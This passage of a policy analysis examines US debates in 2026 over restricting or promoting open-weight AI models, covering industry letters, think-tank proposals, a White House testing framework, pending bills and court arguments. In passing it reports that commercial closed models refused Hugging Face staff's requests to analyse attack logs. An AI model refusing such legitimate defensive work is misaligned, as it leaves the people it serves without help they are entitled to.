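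A ban would also be hard to enforce. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* described enforcement as nearly impossible because businesses can keep copies of the weights. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that no detailed safety standards existed for American models.

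The plan probably did not create this dependence on Chinese models, since it was meant to do the opposite. The dependence also makes some restrictions on open models harder to impose than others. A company that has built a product on Kimi K2.5 would fight a ban on using that model, but it would lose nothing immediately if the government required tests before the next American model came out.

Rules against distillation could still restrict open models indirectly. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer described Chinese distillation as theft of intellectual property, and Axios reports that advocates worry this approach could also restrict open models that their developers built independently. However, Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that officials object to covert distillation on an industrial scale, which would leave ordinary uses of the technique alone.

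### The July letter

On 24 July, the technology industry responded to the talk of a ban with an open letter. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Arcee AI and Reflection AI. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to the updated list in Microsoft's version of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

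The signatories acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". They also wanted public investment in computing, datasets and evaluation tools.

Almost every American developer of a major open model signed, including OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Amazon, but Ai2 is not on the list. The Axios article *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline. DoorDash, one of the three companies whose use of Chinese models the House committees examined, signed as a user.

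Two days before the letter, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open models. OpenAI's signature is less of a reversal than that suggests, because the letter opposes prohibition and says little about testing. A company could sign it and still want a national system of tests. OpenAI's spokesperson had already said that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness".

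The lobbying was considerable but shows little sign of having drawn on the endorsement. The letter never mentions the plan, although the White House's call for American open models a year earlier would have been an obvious argument. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* observes that the letter does not mention China either. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that many signatories, including Nvidia, also had commercial reasons to oppose restrictions.

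The plan may have had more effect through companies that committed money after it came out. One of them, Reflection AI, raised $2 billion and was among the first 25 signatories. A company with that much at stake will oppose restrictions under any president. The endorsement therefore helped create a lobby that will outlast the administration, if it helped Reflection raise the money.

### What Anthropic, Nvidia, Cato and the Manhattan Institute want

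In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever sought a ban. He wrote that barring American businesses from using open models would not stop criminals or hostile governments, since the ban would be unlikely to cover them. His main worry was that authoritarian governments could build stronger AI than the United States, a danger he thought did not depend on whether they published the weights.

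Amodei asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He accepted that the tests would work only if they were global, which means China would have to take part.

Nvidia opposes singling out open models. On the day of Anthropic's statement, it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose more than 25 members want regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". The attack on Hugging Face supports part of Nvidia's case. Hugging Face's staff analysed the attack logs with GLM-5.2 on their own servers after commercial closed models refused their requests. But GLM-5.2 is Chinese and was already public, and the incident could equally support giving defenders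 vetted access to closed models with fewer filters.

Nvidia and Anthropic mainly disagree about when the government should act. The July letter, which Nvidia signed, refers to protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants tests before release to determine whether the government should act. He expects biology to favour attackers, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years. Nobody can withdraw open weights once they are released, so a rule that waits for demonstrated harm can restrict only later models. Anthropic has an interest in rules that burden its open competitors, although it would have to take the same tests.

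The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers government restriction a greater risk than open models. It argues that open and closed models suit different purposes and that policy should not favour either, though it accepts that the use of Chinese models in some infrastructure deserves discussion. In its example of the benefits for defence, it wrongly attributes the attack on Hugging Face to Anthropic's Claude, when the agents were OpenAI's. Its principle of neutrality also counts against the plan, which favoured open models by promoting them.

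The Manhattan Institute wants a much firmer commitment to open-weight models than the plan's. The leading laboratories are asking Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The institute proposes that laboratories claiming this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

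The aim is to give developers a reason to build on American models. The institute cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads in the year to February 2026 and American models for 36.5%. It attributes part of the gap to American companies publishing open models irregularly.

A later government would find this arrangement harder to undo than the plan, because companies would have given something up in return for legal protection and customers would have planned around the schedule. But the evaluations would provide a regular point at which a release could be stopped, which the plan lacks. The institute itself thinks that the range of models strong enough to beat Chinese ones and safe enough to publish is narrow. If Chinese models improve, evaluators could face pressure to pass stronger American ones.

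### The August testing framework

On 4 August the White House showed technology companies the framework that the June order had called for. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three unnamed people, that it would cover the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic but not open-weight models.

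*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported in its headline that American open-weight models were exempt from the framework, while The Straits Times, as noted earlier, reported that Chinese ones would be spared. The two accounts are compatible because, according to Xinhua, the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. It therefore leaves out open-weight models from both countries, and excludes the Chinese ones for being foreign as well as open.

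The exemption does not mean officials judged Chinese models safe. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for these models. The framework relies on developers' voluntary cooperation, which Moonshot and Alibaba had little reason to offer. The administration could still restrict their models in other ways.

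Reports also differ on whether the exemption is permanent. Dahlkamp and colleagues mention no end to it, whereas Xinhua says that open models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply. Xinhua's account is more specific and fits the framework's focus on the most capable models, since open models were less capable at the time. Most likely, the exemption covers all current open models but officials can withdraw it.

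According to Xinhua, the White House did not intend to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot tell how capable an open model would have to be before officials asked for a voluntary review.

The exemption came eleven days after the industry letter, and it is the best evidence that official support protects open models. But a White House that had never endorsed open models could have made the same exemption because of the voluntary design, the limits of American authority over Chinese companies, or the open models' weaker abilities.

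### Bills before and after the November elections

In 2026, members of Congress proposed measures both to promote and to restrict open-weight models. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, criticises the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans. According to the article, the bill would promote American open models and require regular public announcements about the risks of using models from foreign adversaries. Congress advanced the bill in early September, but its later progress is unclear.

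Several other bills would give the government more control over advanced models. They differ in whether they could stop an open release.

| Proposal | Main provision | Effect on American open weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Risk plans, incident reports and outside audits for developers of frontier models | Adds duties but does not itself block a release | In a House committee; a sponsor is rewriting it |
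| House "kill switch" bill | Government power to shut down or restrict risky models | Cannot switch off downloaded copies | Unveiled in July |
| Senate draft | A duty of care and power to block unsafe models | Could stop a release | Under negotiation in September |
| China FIREWALL Act | No Chinese open-weight models on government devices or in software that agencies buy | None | In a House committee since October |
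| American AI Security Act | Mandatory review by the National Security Agency (NSA) before release | Could delay or stop a release | Introduced 10 November |

*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links the shutdown bill to the attack on Hugging Face. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate draft would also override state AI laws.

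The American AI Security Act comes closest to what Amodei asked for. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model and information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, unless the government missed its deadline. MeriTalk mentions no exemption for open weights.

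The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft's strictest duties applied to companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The revenue threshold would separate Meta and Amazon from a small developer such as Arcee AI, whether or not they published their weights. A different transparency bill exempts "fully open-source" models, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*. Under a strict definition of that term, Ai2's Olmo models would qualify but OpenAI's gpt-oss would not.

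Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that no part of the Obernolte and Trahan package had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act to allow stricter state laws and may go ahead without Obernolte. House Republicans hope to pass their version before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Any bill not enacted by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

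The June order remains in force whoever controls Congress, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for rules on frontier models, including mandatory kill switches. But the Democrats lack the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. A law restricting open weights will therefore probably need Trump's signature until January 2029. His administration's support for open models could make him less willing to sign one, though he has also accepted controls that the plan did not foresee.

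### Arguments in court

The plan would give a company little help in a lawsuit against a later restriction. Under the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations*, an agency that changes its position must acknowledge the change and give good reasons, and it must explain itself more fully if people have relied on the old position. A court would probably give little weight to a developer's argument that it spent heavily on open models because the government encouraged them, since the plan only recommended actions and promised developers nothing. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from this kind of court review, and the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June.

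Free speech offers a stronger argument against restriction, and it does not depend on the plan. When the government tried to control exports of encryption software in the 1990s, two federal appeals courts treated source code as protected speech, although one later withdrew its ruling. It is uncertain whether courts would extend this to weights, which people do not write or read. Even if they did, the government could defend a narrow restriction on security grounds.

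If it became law, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act would bind later governments more than the plan does, because a new president can drop a predecessor's policy but cannot repeal a statute. But a law that promotes open models would not necessarily prevent the government from testing them.

### What a later government could still restrict

A government that changes its mind can control models that developers have not yet published, but it has only partial influence over the rest.

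| Measure | Model not yet published | Weights already published |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory tests before release | Can delay or stop publication | No effect |
| Power to shut down a model | Can close the developer's own service | Leaves downloaded copies running |
| Rules for companies that host models | Makes publication less attractive | Can cut off users who lack their own hardware |
| Ban on government use | Removes one group of customers | Ends federal use only |
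| Controls on advanced chips | Slows training | Makes the largest models harder to run abroad |

Regulating hosting companies may be the most effective way to restrict a model after its weights are published, at least if the model is very large. Few people can run Kimi K3 or Ergo themselves, so most would use a hosting company, which the government can identify and regulate. LAMEHUG's operators also depended on a host, even though their model was fairly small. The same rules would do little to restrict gpt-oss-20b, which runs on a laptop.

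A law requiring a kill switch in every frontier model could restrict open weights more than its supporters intend. Developers cannot shut down a model once they have published its weights, so unless Congress made an exception, the law would amount to a ban on open releases of frontier models.

Modified copies also make restriction harder. The American AI Security Act would require a new review after substantial modifications. That is manageable for a few large developers, but 10a Labs counted more than 300 newly altered open models a month, many made by people the government could not easily find. Reviewing the original model, including how it behaves after tampering, would be more practical than reviewing each modified copy.

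American law also cannot control what Chinese companies publish. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests making access to the American market conditional on safety tests for every model, including Chinese open-weight ones. This could keep a dangerous model off American hosts and out of American products, but a criminal could still download it from a foreign site.

If Congress passed the American AI Security Act in 2027, the law would come too late to restrict Muse Spark Open, Ergo, or any stronger model that a company published before it took effect.
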